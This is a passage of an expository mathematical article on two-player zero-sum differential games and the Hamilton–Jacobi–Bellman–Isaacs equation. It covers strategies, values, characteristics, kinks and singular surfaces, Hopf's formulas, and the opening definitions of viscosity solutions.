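# Differential games and viscosity solutions of the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman–Isaacs equation

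## What is a differential game, and which equation should its value satisfy?

A differential game is a contest in continuous time between two players who control the same system. The system follows a differential equation that both players influence at every instant. One player tries to minimize a single number, the payoff, and the other tries to maximize it. The subject grew out of military pursuit problems in the early 1950s and now lies between game theory, control engineering and the theory of partial differential equations. The opponent need not be a person. For example, engineers who want an aircraft to land safely in windshear can model the gusts as an adversary's moves and prepare for the worst of them. Bardi (2023), in *Notes of the course "Differential Equations"*, traces this use back to the mathematician Wendell Fleming in 1961.

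The value of a game is the payoff that results when both sides play as well as they can. It depends on the starting time and state, and it should satisfy a partial differential equation called the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman–Isaacs equation, or the Isaacs equation for short. The value often lacks the derivatives that appear in this equation. In the early 1980s Michael Crandall and Pierre-Louis Lions introduced viscosity solutions, which allow a function with kinks to solve such an equation, and this made the link between game and equation rigorous. Deriving the equation first requires defining the game, which is harder than it looks.

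### From a chase to a system of equations

A driver wants to run down a pedestrian in a large empty parking lot. The pedestrian cannot outrun the car and can only hope to evade it until help arrives. Rufus Isaacs, the founder of the theory of differential games, included this game in his first report on the subject, according to *Rufus Philip Isaacs*, a biography in the MacTutor history of mathematics archive. He was working at the RAND Corporation, then a research centre for the US Air Force, where the practical question was how a missile should chase an aircraft. For every guidance scheme his colleagues proposed, someone could think of a manoeuvre that defeated it. Isaacs concluded that they could not answer the question without also asking how the aircraft should best evade the missile.

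The parking-lot chase contains all the parts of a differential game. Its state x is a list of numbers that describes the situation at one moment: where the car is, where it is heading, where the pedestrian stands. The driver's control is the steering and the pedestrian's is the direction of flight. The payoff is the time until capture. In general, player a chooses an action a(s) from a set A at each time s, player b chooses b(s) from a set B, and the state obeys

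x'(s) = f(s, x(s), a(s), b(s)), starting from x(t) = x.

Most of the theory is simplest when the game stops at a fixed time T. The payoff is then

J = ∫ₜᵀ L(s, x(s), a(s), b(s)) ds + g(x(T)),

a running cost L that accumulates along the way plus a terminal cost g. Player a minimises J and player b maximises it. Some regularity is necessary. Bardi takes A and B compact (closed and bounded, for sets of vectors), and f, L and g continuous, bounded and Lipschitz in the state, which means that they change by at most a constant times the distance between two states. Any pair of measurable controls then produces exactly one trajectory. The running cost is a convenience, since one can always add a coordinate to the state that records the cost so far and charge it at the end.

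One very small game will serve as a test case throughout. The state is a point on the line, with

x' = 2a + b, a and b in [−1, 1].

Player a can push twice as hard as player b. There is no running cost, and the terminal cost g can vary.

### Why "play well" is hard to define

If each player chooses a whole control, a function of time, before the start, neither can react to the other. Bardi's counterexample is a chase around a table, where each person watches the other and decides which way to turn while running. The natural remedy is a feedback rule, a = φ(t,x) for one player and b = ψ(t,x) for the other, which prescribes an action for every time t and state x.

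Under feedback rules, the state may have no trajectory or more than one, as the test game shows. Suppose player a tries to hold the state at 0 by pushing left (a = −1) when x > 0, pushing right (a = 1) when x < 0, and resting (a = 0) when x = 0. If player b does nothing, a state that starts at 0 stays there. But if player b pushes steadily with b = 1, the differential equation has no solution starting from 0. The state cannot stay at 0, because its velocity there is 1, and it cannot leave, because the velocity is −2 + 1 = −1 to the right of 0 and 2 + 1 = 3 to the left, which would drive it back from either side. A real device would chatter around 0, but without a trajectory the payoff is undefined. Other rules allow more than one trajectory. If player a rests and player b pushes right when x ≥ 0 and left when x < 0, a state that starts at 0 can move off in either direction.

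Allowing only Lipschitz feedback rules would prevent these problems, but it would also exclude the best play in many games, since Bernhard (2015), in *Pursuit-Evasion Games and Zero-sum Two-person Differential Games*, points out that many examples have no solution without discontinuous rules. Yet "the minimum over φ of the maximum over ψ" has no meaning until we specify which rules φ and ψ are allowed. We also cannot specify them for each player separately, because in the example with b = 1, whether player a's rule produces a trajectory depends on what player b does.

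Robert Elliott and Nigel Kalton built their theory on a different kind of rule, which Pravin Varaiya and Emilio Roxin had introduced shortly before. A nonanticipative strategy for player a is a map α that takes a whole control b(·) of the opponent and returns a control α[b](·), such that if two controls b and b̂ agree up to time s, then α[b] and α[b̂] also agree up to time s. The reply can therefore depend on what the opponent has done so far, but not on what he will do later. Constant actions and instant replies such as a(s) = −b(s) are nonanticipative strategies. A feedback rule is also one, provided that it produces a single trajectory against every control of the opponent. Once b(·) is given, both controls are functions of time alone, so the problem of missing trajectories does not arise.

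Both players cannot have strategies at once, though. Let α copy the opponent, a(s) = b(s), and let player b's strategy be to play −1 whenever a(s) > 0 and +1 otherwise. No pair of controls fits both rules. So the definition gives a strategy to one side and a mere control to the other, in both possible ways:

V⁻(t,x) = inf over strategies α of sup over controls b of J(t, x, α[b], b),

V⁺(t,x) = sup over strategies β of inf over controls a of J(t, x, a, β[a]).

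Inf and sup are the lowest and highest payoffs that the players can approach, whether or not they can attain them. The minimiser reacts in the lower value V⁻, and the maximiser reacts in the upper value V⁺. The player with only a control gives up less than it seems, because once one side has settled on a rule, the other can do as well with a suitable function of time as with any rule, by a lemma of Leonard Berkovitz that Bernhard states. The reacting player's advantage comes from seeing the opponent's action at the instant of replying, which no real player could do.

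This makes V⁻ and V⁺ extreme cases. Bardi remarks that any more realistic notion of value lies between them, so if they coincide, the unrealistic advantage has no effect and all reasonable definitions agree. The game then has a value V = V⁻ = V⁺. The lower value V⁻ is indeed at most the upper value V⁺, but this is not obvious from formulas that mix strategies and controls. Bardi derives it from the comparison principle, the theorem used to prove uniqueness for viscosity solutions.

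### From a short stretch of play to an equation

Cut the game at a slightly later time t + h. Whatever happened before, the players then face a fresh game that starts from the state they have reached, and optimal play from there is worth V⁻(t + h, x(t + h)). Hence

V⁻(t,x) = inf over α of sup over b of { ∫ₜᵗ⁺ʰ L ds + V⁻(t + h, x(t + h)) }.

This is the dynamic programming principle. The value now equals the value of playing for a short time and then receiving the value of the state reached. Isaacs found the principle independently and called it the tenet of transition; in control theory it is named after Richard Bellman. It holds for V⁻ and V⁺ under Bardi's assumptions, even if they are not smooth.

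Suppose now, without any justification, that V⁻ is smooth. Write V_t for its derivative in time and DV for its gradient in the state. By the chain rule, V⁻ changes along the trajectory at the rate V_t + DV·f. Insert this in the principle, subtract V⁻(t,x) from both sides and divide by h:

0 = inf over α of sup over b of (1/h) ∫ₜᵗ⁺ʰ { V_t + L + DV·f } ds.

As h shrinks, the time and the state inside the integral hardly move from (t,x), and only the controls still vary. Player a sees each action b(s) and answers with whatever makes L + DV·f smallest. Player b cannot prevent this, and does best to hold the one action whose best answer leaves that quantity largest. The average therefore tends to a maximum over b of a minimum over a. (Bardi proves this step as a lemma; the only delicate part is to choose the answers so that they form a measurable function.) The function of t, x and a vector p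 that comes out is the lower Hamiltonian,

H⁻(t,x,p) = max over b of min over a of { L(t,x,a,b) + p·f(t,x,a,b) },

and the lower value satisfies

−V_t − H⁻(t,x,DV) = 0, with V(T,x) = g(x).

The same steps for the upper value give the upper Hamiltonian H⁺, which reverses the order to the min over a of the max over b. The minus signs in the equation make no difference for a smooth function, but they matter later, when inequalities replace the equation.

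The Isaacs equation replaces the game over the interval from t to T with a one-move game at a single instant, in which p = DV is the rate at which the value changes with the state. Without player b, only a minimum remains, and the equation becomes Bellman's equation of optimal control.

### When the order of moves is irrelevant

Whoever moves second in the one-move game knows more, so H⁻ ≤ H⁺. Isaacs' condition requires that H⁻ = H⁺ for every t, x and p. Both values then satisfy the same equation with a single Hamiltonian H, so one should expect them to be equal.

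The condition is easy to recognise in one large class of games. Suppose that each player's control enters separately:

f = f₁(t,x,a) + f₂(t,x,b) and L = L₁(t,x,a) + L₂(t,x,b).

Then L + p·f is a quantity that depends on a plus a quantity that depends on b. The minimum over a acts only on the first term and the maximum over b only on the second, so

H⁻ = H⁺ = min over a of { L₁ + p·f₁ } + max over b of { L₂ + p·f₂ }.

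Pursuit games satisfy Isaacs' condition automatically, as Bernhard notes. Each player's control moves only that player, and the running cost is just elapsed time. The condition can fail when the controls interact, as in x' = (a − b)², where one player wants the two controls to match and the other wants them to differ.

In the test game p·f = 2pa + pb. Player a can bring 2pa down to −2|p| by pushing against the sign of p, and player b can bring pb up to |p|. So

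H(p) = −2|p| + |p| = −|p|,

and the Isaacs equation reads −V_t + |V_x| = 0.

Take the terminal payoff g(x) = x, so that player a wants to finish as far to the left as possible. (This g is unbounded, but the speed never exceeds 3, so from any given start only a bounded stretch of the line is within reach.) With τ = T − t for the time to go, the candidate is

V(t,x) = x − τ.

Its time derivative is 1, because τ falls as t rises, and its space derivative is 1. The equation becomes −1 + |1| = 0, and the function equals x at τ = 0. It is a classical solution because it has continuous derivatives and satisfies the equation at every point.

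### What a smooth solution is good for

The derivation of the equation assumed that the value is smooth. The verification theorem does not need this assumption, because it starts from a smooth solution of the equation and shows that this solution is the value. Suppose that Isaacs' condition holds and that W, with continuous first derivatives up to and including time T, satisfies −W_t − H(t,x,DW) = 0 and W(T,x) = g(x). Then V⁻ = V⁺ = W.

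For the proof, write

F(s,y,a,b) = W_t(s,y) + DW(s,y)·f(s,y,a,b) + L(s,y,a,b).

Along any trajectory F is the rate of change of W plus the running cost. Integrate it from t to T and use W(T,x) = g(x), and the result is

J − W(t,x) = ∫ₜᵀ F ds.

It remains to determine who controls the sign of F. The equation for W means that min over a of max over b of F is 0 at every point, and by Isaacs' condition max over b of min over a of F is also 0.

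Player a observes the state only at times spaced δ apart. Each time, he picks an action that minimises the maximum of F over player b's actions at the current state, and he holds it until the next observation. At the observation times, F ≤ 0 whatever player b does. Between them, the state moves by at most a constant times δ, and F is uniformly continuous on the bounded region that the trajectory can reach, so F stays below some ω(δ) that tends to 0 as δ does. Therefore J ≤ W(t,x) + (T − t)ω(δ).

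Player a can do this without knowing the opponent's current action. The guarantee holds against any control of player b, which gives V⁻ ≤ W, and against any nonanticipative strategy of player b, which gives V⁺ ≤ W. Similarly, player b can choose an action that maximises the minimum of F, which gives V⁻ ≥ W and V⁺ ≥ W. Therefore V⁻ = V⁺ = W.

The proof also shows how to play well. At each point, player a should choose an action that minimises the maximum of L + DW·f over b's actions, and player b should choose one that maximises its minimum over a's actions. To do this, each player needs to know only the gradient of W. If these rules produce proper trajectories, no sampling is necessary and the guarantees are exact. Bardi states the theorem for such feedback rules, assuming that the optimal actions depend continuously on x and p and that the trajectories exist.

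In the test game with g(x) = x, the gradient is 1 everywhere. Player a should always play −1 and player b always +1, so the state drifts left at speed 1 and the game ends at x − τ. If player b rests for half of the time, the game ends at x − 1.5τ, which is worse for him.

### Games with a smooth value

A richer class of solvable examples has linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Let

x' = Ax + Ba + Cb,

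where A, B and C are now matrices and the controls are vectors of any size. The running cost is ½xᵀMx + ½|a|² − ½|b|² and the terminal cost is ½xᵀQx, so each player pays for effort. The optimal actions for a given p are a = −Bᵀp and b = Cᵀp. Try a quadratic value, W = ½xᵀK(t)x with K symmetric. The Isaacs equation then collapses to an ordinary differential equation for the matrix K, a Riccati equation:

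K' = −KA − AᵀK − M + K(BBᵀ − CCᵀ)K, K(T) = Q.

W is smooth as long as K exists, and the optimal feedback rules are then linear in the state, hence Lipschitz. The verification argument therefore works with exact feedback, even though the control sets are unbounded.

How long K exists depends on which player is stronger. A solution always exists for a short time before T. Bardi shows that it exists for all earlier times if M, Q and BBᵀ − CCᵀ are positive semidefinite. The last condition means, roughly, that the minimiser can push at least as hard as the maximiser in every direction. For example, in one dimension with A = M = 0 and terminal cost ½qx², where q > 0, the dynamics x' = 2a + b give K = q/(1 + 3qτ), which is finite for every time to go τ ≥ 0. If we exchange the strengths, so that x' = a + 2b, then K = q/(1 − 3qτ), which blows up at τ = 1/(3q).

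The value can also be smooth outside this class. Bardi studies a model in which two firms compete for market share by advertising. If x is the share of player b's firm, it follows x' = (1 − x)b − xa, since each firm's spending wins over the other's customers. Advertising costs are quadratic, and the zero-sum payoff is the difference between the two firms' profits. Up to a term that no choice affects, the value is linear in the share, c(t) + K(t)x, with K' = K² − r, where r is the sum of the two firms' revenue rates per unit of market share. This K exists for all times before the end of the game. Player b should spend (1 − x)K and player a should spend xK, so each firm advertises in proportion to the customers it does not have.

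Such examples are exceptions. Bardi warns that even for a single player, the equation in general has no classical solution, and that the action that minimises the Hamiltonian need not depend continuously on the state.

### The search for a definition

Isaacs developed most of the practical methods for differential games early, but without rigorous foundations. He joined RAND in 1948, and his first paper on the subject, *Games of Pursuit*, dates from November 1951, according to Breitner's *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games*. His colleagues were enthusiastic for a while. Then, as MacTutor quotes him, he heard "Too hard", "Not rigorous" and "No existence theorem", and a journal rejected the paper. In *Differential Games II* (1954), Isaacs worked on the mathematical definition of a differential game. Around the end of that year he summarised his research in four memoranda,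 which Breitner's *The Genesis of Differential Games in Light of Isaacs' Contributions* identifies as the basis of the 1965 book *Differential Games*. Until that book appeared, the theory circulated only in RAND papers.

Isaacs did not resolve the colleagues' complaint in his book. In the preface, excerpted in MacTutor's *Reviews of Isaacs' Differential Games*, he concedes that the lack of existence and uniqueness theorems may strike some readers as heresy. He defends the omission on the grounds that the subject depends on particular problems, which are so diverse that general theorems would become unwieldy. He solved his games by piecing together smooth solutions and studying the surfaces where the pieces meet. Omitting the theorems made sense for someone analysing missiles and cars, but it left open what the functions he computed were values of.

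Berkovitz and Fleming (1955), in *On Differential Games with Integral Payoff*, used the calculus of variations to find necessary conditions for a saddle point, a pair of choices where neither player gains by changing theirs alone. They then strengthened these into sufficient conditions. In the Soviet Union, Lev Pontryagin's group worked on the same pursuit problems, though Bernhard notes that the group's early chapter on pursuit lacked feedback strategies. In 1961, Fleming defined the value as a limit of games played in discrete time steps, and Avner Friedman developed a related limit in his 1971 book.

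Nikolai Krasovskii and Andrei Subbotin instead widened the notion of a solution of a differential equation so that discontinuous feedback rules could produce trajectories. Krasovskii (1978), in *Control under Incomplete Information and Differential Games*, a congress lecture in Helsinki, presented his school's approach as one formalisation among several and related it to the work of Fleming, Friedman, Roxin, Varaiya, Elliott, Kalton and others. The nonanticipative strategies of Varaiya and Roxin date from the late 1960s, and Elliott and Kalton's memoir on the existence of value appeared in 1972. Elliott and Kalton (1974), in *Cauchy problems for certain Isaacs-Bellman equations and games of survival*, came close to the later theory by bounding the value from above and below with functions that satisfy the Isaacs equation only as an inequality.

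By then there were several definitions of value, with proofs that a value exists under each. Bernhard writes that whether they all gave the same number remained an issue until viscosity solutions arrived. Every one of these values should satisfy the Isaacs equation, so the equation was the obvious way to compare them. But Lions and Souganidis (1984), in *Differential Games, Optimal Control and Directional Derivatives of Viscosity Solutions*, observed that values are usually not smooth enough for the equation to make sense in any obvious way, and that much of the earlier literature had been working around this problem.

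## Why does the value have kinks even when the game's data are smooth?

A smooth solution of the Isaacs equation is the value of the game, by the verification theorem, so the next step is to construct one. The classical tool for first-order equations is the method of characteristics, which follows optimal play backwards from the end of the game. This works close to the end, but further back, in most games, paths that end at different states start from the same state, and the value has a kink there.

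### Following optimal play backwards

Suppose that V is smooth and that Isaacs' condition holds. Let x(s) be an optimal path and p(s) = DV(s, x(s)) the gradient of the value along it. The optimal actions depend only on s, x and p. Where H is differentiable in p, the velocity that they produce is its derivative H_p. If we differentiate the Isaacs equation in x and follow the result along the path, the second derivatives of V cancel and leave

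x' = H_p(s, x, p), p' = −H_x(s, x, p).

The value changes along the path at the rate −L, since cost already accumulated no longer counts. A path that ends at z has value g(z) and gradient Dg(z) at the terminal time, which gives us all the starting data for these equations. We can therefore replace the partial differential equation with a family of ordinary ones, one for each endpoint z, and integrate them backwards. Isaacs also used these equations, and Bernhard presents them under Isaacs' name for them, the retrograde path equations. As long as exactly one path passes through each state, the value there is g(z) plus the running cost along that path from the state to z.

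How long the solution stays smooth depends on how strongly the data curve. When H depends only on p, Roos (2018) shows in *Non-existence of Global Characteristics for Viscosity Solutions* that the solution is smooth as long as the time to go, τ, is below 1/(BC), where B bounds the second derivatives of g and C bounds those of H. The quadratic game x' = a + 2b with terminal cost ½qx² shows that this bound is sharp. Here B = q, and the Hamiltonian (3/2)p² gives C = 3. The path that ends at z starts at z(1 − 3qτ). When τ reaches 1/(3q), every path starts at 0, and the solution of the Riccati equation blows up at the same moment.

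Usually the paths cross in pairs rather than all meeting at one point. Crandall and Lions (1983) say in *Viscosity solutions of Hamilton-Jacobi equations* that the method of characteristics yields only local results because of such crossings.

### A kink in the test game

The test game x' = 2a + b now has the terminal payoff −x². Player a wants to finish far from 0, on either side, and player b wants to finish close to it.

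At the endpoint z the gradient is −2z. Since H(p) = −|p|, the velocity H_p is −sign(p), which is +1 for z > 0 and −1 for z < 0. Player a pushes outwards at speed 2 and player b pushes back at speed 1, so the state drifts outwards at speed 1. The gradient is constant along each path because H does not depend on x, and the value is constant because there is no running cost. So the path that ends at z starts at z − sign(z)τ, and the value along it is −z².

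Every state with |x| < τ lies on two of these paths, one that ends on the right and one that ends on the left. With τ = 1 and x = −0.5, one path runs right to z = 0.5 and gives the value −0.25, while the other runs left to z = −1.5 and gives −2.25. Both satisfy the retrograde equations at every instant, so we have to go back to the game to find out which is wrong. If player a pushes left throughout, the state finishes at −1.5 or further left whatever player b does, so the payoff is at most −2.25. Player b can keep the payoff from falling below −2.25 by replying with b = −a, which leaves x' = a, so the state moves by at most 1. The value is therefore −2.25, and the path to 0.5 is a mistake by player a, who first has to travel back through 0.

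The same argument from any starting point gives

V(t,x) = −(|x| + τ)².

As x passes through 0 from left to right, the slope of V jumps from 2τ to −2τ. The value therefore has a kink at every time before the end, even though the dynamics are linear and the payoff is a polynomial. This kink appears immediately because H also has a kink, at p = 0, so Roos's guarantee does not apply.

At x = 0, player a does equally well going left or right, since both lead to −τ². He has to choose one, because time spent at 0 is lost. The kink occurs where two different plans are equally good and a small displacement makes one of them better.

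### One player makes ridges, two players also make valleys

The kink at 0 is concave, so the graph has a ridge there. When a single player minimises and the data are smooth, all kinks are of this kind. For a fixed control, the cost J is a smooth function of the starting state, and its second derivatives stay below a constant C that is the same for all controls. The value is the lowest of these functions. Where two smooth graphs cross, any kink in the lower of the two is a ridge.

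The function V − (C/2)|x|² is concave, so V is semiconcave. Cannarsa and Cheng (2021), in *Singularities of Solutions of Hamilton-Jacobi Equations*, describe this as the most regularity one should expect from such problems. Countably many Lipschitz surfaces of dimension n − 1 can cover the set of kinks of a semiconcave function of n variables. Rifford (2007), in *On viscosity solutions of certain Hamilton-Jacobi equations*, adds that under the usual assumptions on H, the closure of this set contains no open region and the solution has Lipschitz first derivatives away from that closure. Cannarsa and Cheng also review results in which a kink, once formed, persists as the time to go increases.

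A second player introduces a maximum, and the higher of two crossing graphs has a valley-shaped kink where they cross. The test game does not show this effect because its Hamiltonian, −|p|, is also that of a one-player problem, x' = a with a in [−1, 1], in which player a has only the strength left after cancelling player b. The two problems therefore have the same equation and the same value.

A game in the plane removes the coincidence. Let

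x' = 2a₁ + b₁, y' = a₂ + 2b₂,

with all four controls in [−1, 1] and the terminal payoff −x² + y². Player a is the stronger player horizontally and player b vertically. The coordinates do not interact, so each player can treat them separately, and

V = −(|x| + τ)² + (|y| + τ)².

The value has a ridge along the line x = 0, where player a is indifferent between left and right. It has a valley along y = 0, where the slope in y jumps from −2τ to 2τ and player b is indifferent between up and down. The ridge and the valley cross at the origin, and near that point neither V nor −V is semiconcave.

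The difference is visible in the Hamiltonian. For a minimiser alone, H is a minimum of functions that are linear in p, hence concave. For a maximiser alone it is convex. Here

H(p₁, p₂) = −|p₁| + |p₂|,

which is neither. Some games still have kinks of only one kind. If the dynamics are linear and the terminal payoff is convex, for instance, the value is convex in x at every time, as Averbukh, Kumkov and colleagues (2000), in *Visualization of Level Sets and Singular Surfaces in Differential Games*, note. In general, though, a game gives no such control over its kinks.

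This loss matters because, in control, semiconcavity is enough to identify the right solution. Cannarsa and Cheng report that if H is concave, a semiconcave function that satisfies the equation almost everywhere (that is, except on a set of measure zero) is the viscosity solution. Mathematicians used this criterion before viscosity solutions were introduced. It can fail when H is not concave. *Uniqueness of semi-concave weak solutions for Hamilton-Jacobi equations* (2024) constructs a semiconcave function that satisfies the equation almost everywhere but is not the viscosity solution.

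When several paths start from the same state, the method of characteristics can be repaired by taking the lowest of the values they carry if H is concave, or the highest if H is convex. In a game, H may be neither, and then it is possible that no path carries the right value. Wei (2013), in *Viscosity solution of Hamilton-Jacobi equation by a limiting minimax method*, recalls long-known examples in which the viscosity solution agrees with none of the candidates. Roos proved that for every H(p) with bounded second derivatives that is neither convex nor concave, there is a smooth terminal payoff for which, at some time and state, no path from the terminal time carries the right value.

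Such Hamiltonians do come from games. Let player a choose the velocity, x' = a, while player b names a vector b, and let the running cost be H(b) − a·b. The one-move game is then

max over b of min over a of { H(b) + a·(p − b) }.

Player b gets exactly H(p) if he names p and at most H(p) if he names anything else, because a sufficiently fast player a can then make the second term negative enough to cancel any gain. So any Lipschitz H(p) is the lower Hamiltonian of a game, at least for gradients up to a given size. This construction comes from Bardi and Evans's *On Hopf's Formulas for Solutions of Hamilton-Jacobi Equations* (1984).

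When no single path determines the value, several together may. Chen (2024), in *Envelope Presentation of Hamilton–Jacobi Equations from Spin Glasses*, studied an equation with a possibly non-convex Hamiltonian from the physics of disordered magnets. Its solution is an average of the values along characteristic lines, in a form Lawrence Evans had proposed. The weights in the average are not explicit, so the formula is more useful for describing the solution than for computing it.

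### The surfaces where optimal paths meet

Isaacs and his successors worked on kinks long before these theorems. They classified the surfaces between the smooth pieces of the value by how optimal paths behave nearby. Day and Melikyan (2007), in *Simple Singularities for Max-Concave Hamilton-Jacobi Equations and Generalized Characteristics*, give a systematic catalogue for games in which the minimiser has finitely many actions. The main types are these, with paths running forwards in time:

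| Surface | Optimal paths nearby | Gradient of the value | How to find the surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersal | leave on both sides | usually jumps | intersect the two known solutions |
| Universal | arrive from both sides | continuous | solve separate equations for the surface |
| Equivocal | arrive on one side, leave on the other | usually jumps | track it from a known point on it |
| Focal | arrive from both sides | jumps | solve for the surface and both gradients together |

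Both lines in the planar game are dispersal surfaces. In the parking-lot chase, the driver often does best to turn hard until the pedestrian is straight ahead and then to drive straight on. The states with the pedestrian straight ahead form a universal surface. (In games that end with capture, the value can also jump outright, across a barrier.)

On a dispersal surface, two actions can be equally good for one player while the opponent's best reply depends on which one he picks, so the opponent has to guess. Pachter, Von Moll and colleagues studied this problem in *Singular Trajectories in the Two Pursuer One Evader Differential Game*, where two fast cutters chase a slower ship. When the ship is on the line between the cutters, it can flee to either side. If the cutters guess correctly, all three stay in line and the same dilemma returns a moment later, which Isaacs called a "perpetuated dilemma".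 If they guess wrong, they lose only a little, and they lose less the faster they react.

Pachter and colleagues also asked whether the ship could exploit the dilemma by dithering on the spot. Suppose it sits midway between the cutters, one unit from each, and has half their speed. Under optimal play, capture takes 1/√(1 − 0.5²) ≈ 1.155 time units. If the ship dithers infinitely fast, the cutters zigzag towards it and also need 1.155, although they would need only 1 if they knew it was staying put. If it dithers with any finite period, it is caught sooner than under optimal flight. So the ship gains nothing by dithering in this configuration, and the value remains a correct prediction of the capture time despite the kink.

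Equivocal surfaces have no counterpart in one-player control. According to Averbukh and colleagues, an optimal path splits in two when it reaches such a surface. One branch leaves the surface at once, while the other runs along it and can leave at any later moment.

### A gradient that jumps along an optimal path

In control theory, Pontryagin's maximum principle gives necessary conditions for a single player's optimal path. It contains the same equations for x and p, and it requires p to be continuous along the path. In games, p can jump partway along the path, which Bernhard singles out as the major difference from control theory.

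For a single minimiser, the continuity holds because an optimal path that starts where V is smooth never reaches a ridge. Suppose one did. If the start shifts slightly and he keeps the same control, the new path arrives slightly to one side of the ridge. The value at the new start is at most the cost along this path plus the value where it arrives. As a function of the shift, this upper bound has a concave kink at zero, where it equals the value at the original start. But V is smooth there, and a smooth function cannot lie below a concave kink and touch it at the tip. In a game the upper bound is no longer valid, because the opponent need not keep his control when the start shifts.

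Day and Melikyan work out an example from queueing theory. The minimiser decides which of two service priorities to apply, while the maximiser represents fluctuations in the load. The state is a point in the positive quadrant, with velocity w − gᵢ, where w is the maximiser's control and gᵢ is (2, 1) or (½, 2) according to the minimiser's choice. The running cost is ½|x|² − ½|w|². Optimal play switches from the second priority to the first on a curve. Along the lower part of this curve, the value's gradient is continuous. Above about (0.20, 1.22), the curve is an equivocal surface, where the value has a concave kink. An optimal path arrives there tangentially and then leaves on the other side, where the value has a different gradient.

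This makes it harder to construct the solution backwards from the terminal time, because the paths on the far side of the surface run up to it and would continue smoothly across. Day and Melikyan point out that the surface cannot be found from the equations on that side alone, since its position depends on the whole game. Once we know one point on the surface, we can trace the rest by solving a further system of ordinary differential equations, and then start new paths from it. Because these paths begin on the surface and not at the terminal time, the value they carry need not be available on any unbroken path from the end of the game, which helps explain Roos's theorem.

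### How far the geometric method reaches

When the method succeeds, it produces both the value and a map of the whole state space, with the optimal actions in each region and the states where a player's plan changes. Isaacs expected the subject to develop in this direction, and wrote of singular surfaces in 1969 that "through them will the theory be completed" (quoted by Pachter and colleagues).

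The work is laborious, however. The parking-lot chase, or homicidal chauffeur game, has only two parameters: the ratio of the players' speeds and the ratio of the car's turning radius to the capture distance. Yet Antony Merz found 20 qualitatively different solutions in 1971, according to Becker and Garcia (2018), in *The Homicidal Chauffeur Problem*. Around the same time, in a Stanford report, *Linear Pursuit-Evasion Games and the Isotropic Rocket*, Bernhard derived a general condition for corners in optimal paths that covered both Isaacs' equivocal surfaces and a related type, the switch envelope, which John Breakwell had found. But the equations for the switching surface in the rocket game were so complicated that Bernhard could not integrate them numerically, and he could only conjecture the form of the complete solution. Merz had identified focal surfaces, but a general set of equations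 for constructing them came only in 2005, in Melikyan and Bernhard's *Geometry of Optimal Paths around Focal Singular Surfaces in Differential Games*.

Games are hard to solve because Pontryagin's principle has no two-sided version. In control, we can test a single path against the principle and often solve for that path alone. In a game with feedback, a jump of the gradient on one path depends on the neighbouring paths, so we have to construct the whole field at once. Bernhard concluded in 2015 that, apart from special classes such as linear-quadratic games, no practical method of solution exists beyond a state dimension of three or four. Time counts as one of these dimensions if the game changes with time. Even in low dimensions, the analyst has to recognise which surfaces are present and assemble them without gaps. Adding random noise can smooth out the kinks, but it also changes the game.

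### Hopf's formula

For one class of problems, we can write down the solution with all its kinks and without following any paths. Suppose that H depends only on p. Then every linear function p·x + c + τH(p), with fixed p and c, satisfies the Isaacs equation exactly, because its gradient is p and it grows with τ at the rate H(p). In 1965 Eberhard Hopf proposed building other solutions from these. In the convention used here, his two formulas are

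V = inf over z of sup over p of { g(z) + p·(x − z) + τH(p) },

for concave H, and

V = sup over p of inf over z of { g(z) + p·(x − z) + τH(p) },

for convex g and any continuous H. They differ only in the order of inf and sup. Bardi and Evans proved that each gives the unique uniformly continuous viscosity solution, provided that g is Lipschitz. (The quadratic payoffs below are not, but we can change them far away, beyond the reach of play from a given start.)

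With H(p) = −|p|, the supremum over p in the concave-H formula is g(z) if z lies within τ of x and infinite otherwise, so the value is the lowest terminal payoff within distance τ of x. For g(x) = −x², this gives −(|x| + τ)² again.

The formula for convex g is the more surprising one, because it allows Hamiltonians that are neither convex nor concave. It has a simple geometric meaning. For each slope p, the infimum over z gives the plane of that slope that touches the graph of g from below. Move this plane up or down by τH(p), and at each x take the highest of all the planes. In the vertical part of the planar game, g(y) = y² and H(p) = |p|. The touching line of slope p is py − p²/4, and

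sup over p of { py − p²/4 + τ|p| } = (|y| + τ)².

At y = 0 the lines with slopes 2τ and −2τ tie for the highest, and this produces the valley.

If instead g(x) = x² and H(p) = −|p|, both formulas apply and give max(|x| − τ, 0)², which has no kink. The stronger player a now wants to reach 0, so optimal paths converge forwards in time but never cross before the end. Bardi and Evans show more generally that if H is concave and g is convex and Lipschitz with bounded second derivatives, the solution stays classical for any time to go.

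Their proof of the convex-g formula uses the game in which player a chooses the velocity and player b names a vector. Because g is convex, the terminal cost g(x + ∫a ds) is at most the time average of g(x + τa(s)). The payoff is therefore at most an average of payoffs from one-move games, and player a can answer optimally in each. With z = x + τa, the value of the one-move game is Hopf's expression, so the solution is at most that expression. By the comparison principle, the solution must also lie above each of the moving planes, so it is at least Hopf's expression.

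The full planar game, with payoff −x² + y², does not satisfy the assumptions of either formula, and we could solve it only because its coordinates separate. Hopf showed that his functions satisfy the equation almost everywhere and have the right terminal values, but in general many other functions do too. Bardi and Evans set out to close this gap.

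## What is a viscosity solution, and why is it not enough to solve the equation almost everywhere?

The other functions that satisfy the Isaacs equation almost everywhere can be badly wrong. Give the test game x' = 2a + b the terminal payoff 0. The payoff is then 0 whatever the players do, so the value is 0. The constant function u = 0 solves the Isaacs equation −u_t + |u_x| = 0 and has the right terminal data. But now consider

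u(t,x) = min(0, |x| − τ).

At τ = 0 this function is also 0, because |x| is never negative. Where |x| > τ it is constant, so it satisfies the equation. Where 0 < |x| < τ, its time derivative is 1 and its slope is ±1, so the equation becomes −1 + 1 = 0. The only exceptions are the lines x = 0 and |x| = τ, where u has no gradient, and these lines have area zero.

At x = 0 with one unit of time left, this function is −1, but the game's value is 0 because the payoff is always 0. For every m > 0, the function min(0, m(|x| − τ)) also satisfies the equation almost everywhere with terminal data 0. It equals −mτ at x = 0, so increasing m makes the error as large as we like.

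A criterion for identifying the true value of a game cannot depend on the shape of the graph alone. The false solution has a valley at x = 0. For a single minimiser, we could exclude it by forbidding valleys, since semiconcavity rules them out. But the true value of the planar game with payoff −x² + y² also has a valley, so a criterion for games must accept that valley and reject the one at x = 0.

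### Borrowing derivatives from a smooth function

A function has no gradient at a kink, but a smooth function that touches it there does. Let u be continuous for t < T. A smooth test function φ touches u from above at a point (t₀,x₀) if φ = u there and φ ≥ u nearby. It touches u from below if the inequality is φ ≤ u instead.

- u is a viscosity subsolution if −φ_t − H(t₀,x₀,Dφ) ≤ 0 at every point where a test function φ touches u from above.
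- u is a viscosity supersolution if −φ_t − H(t₀,x₀,Dφ) ≥ 0 at every point where a test function φ touches u from below.
- u is a viscosity solution if it is both.

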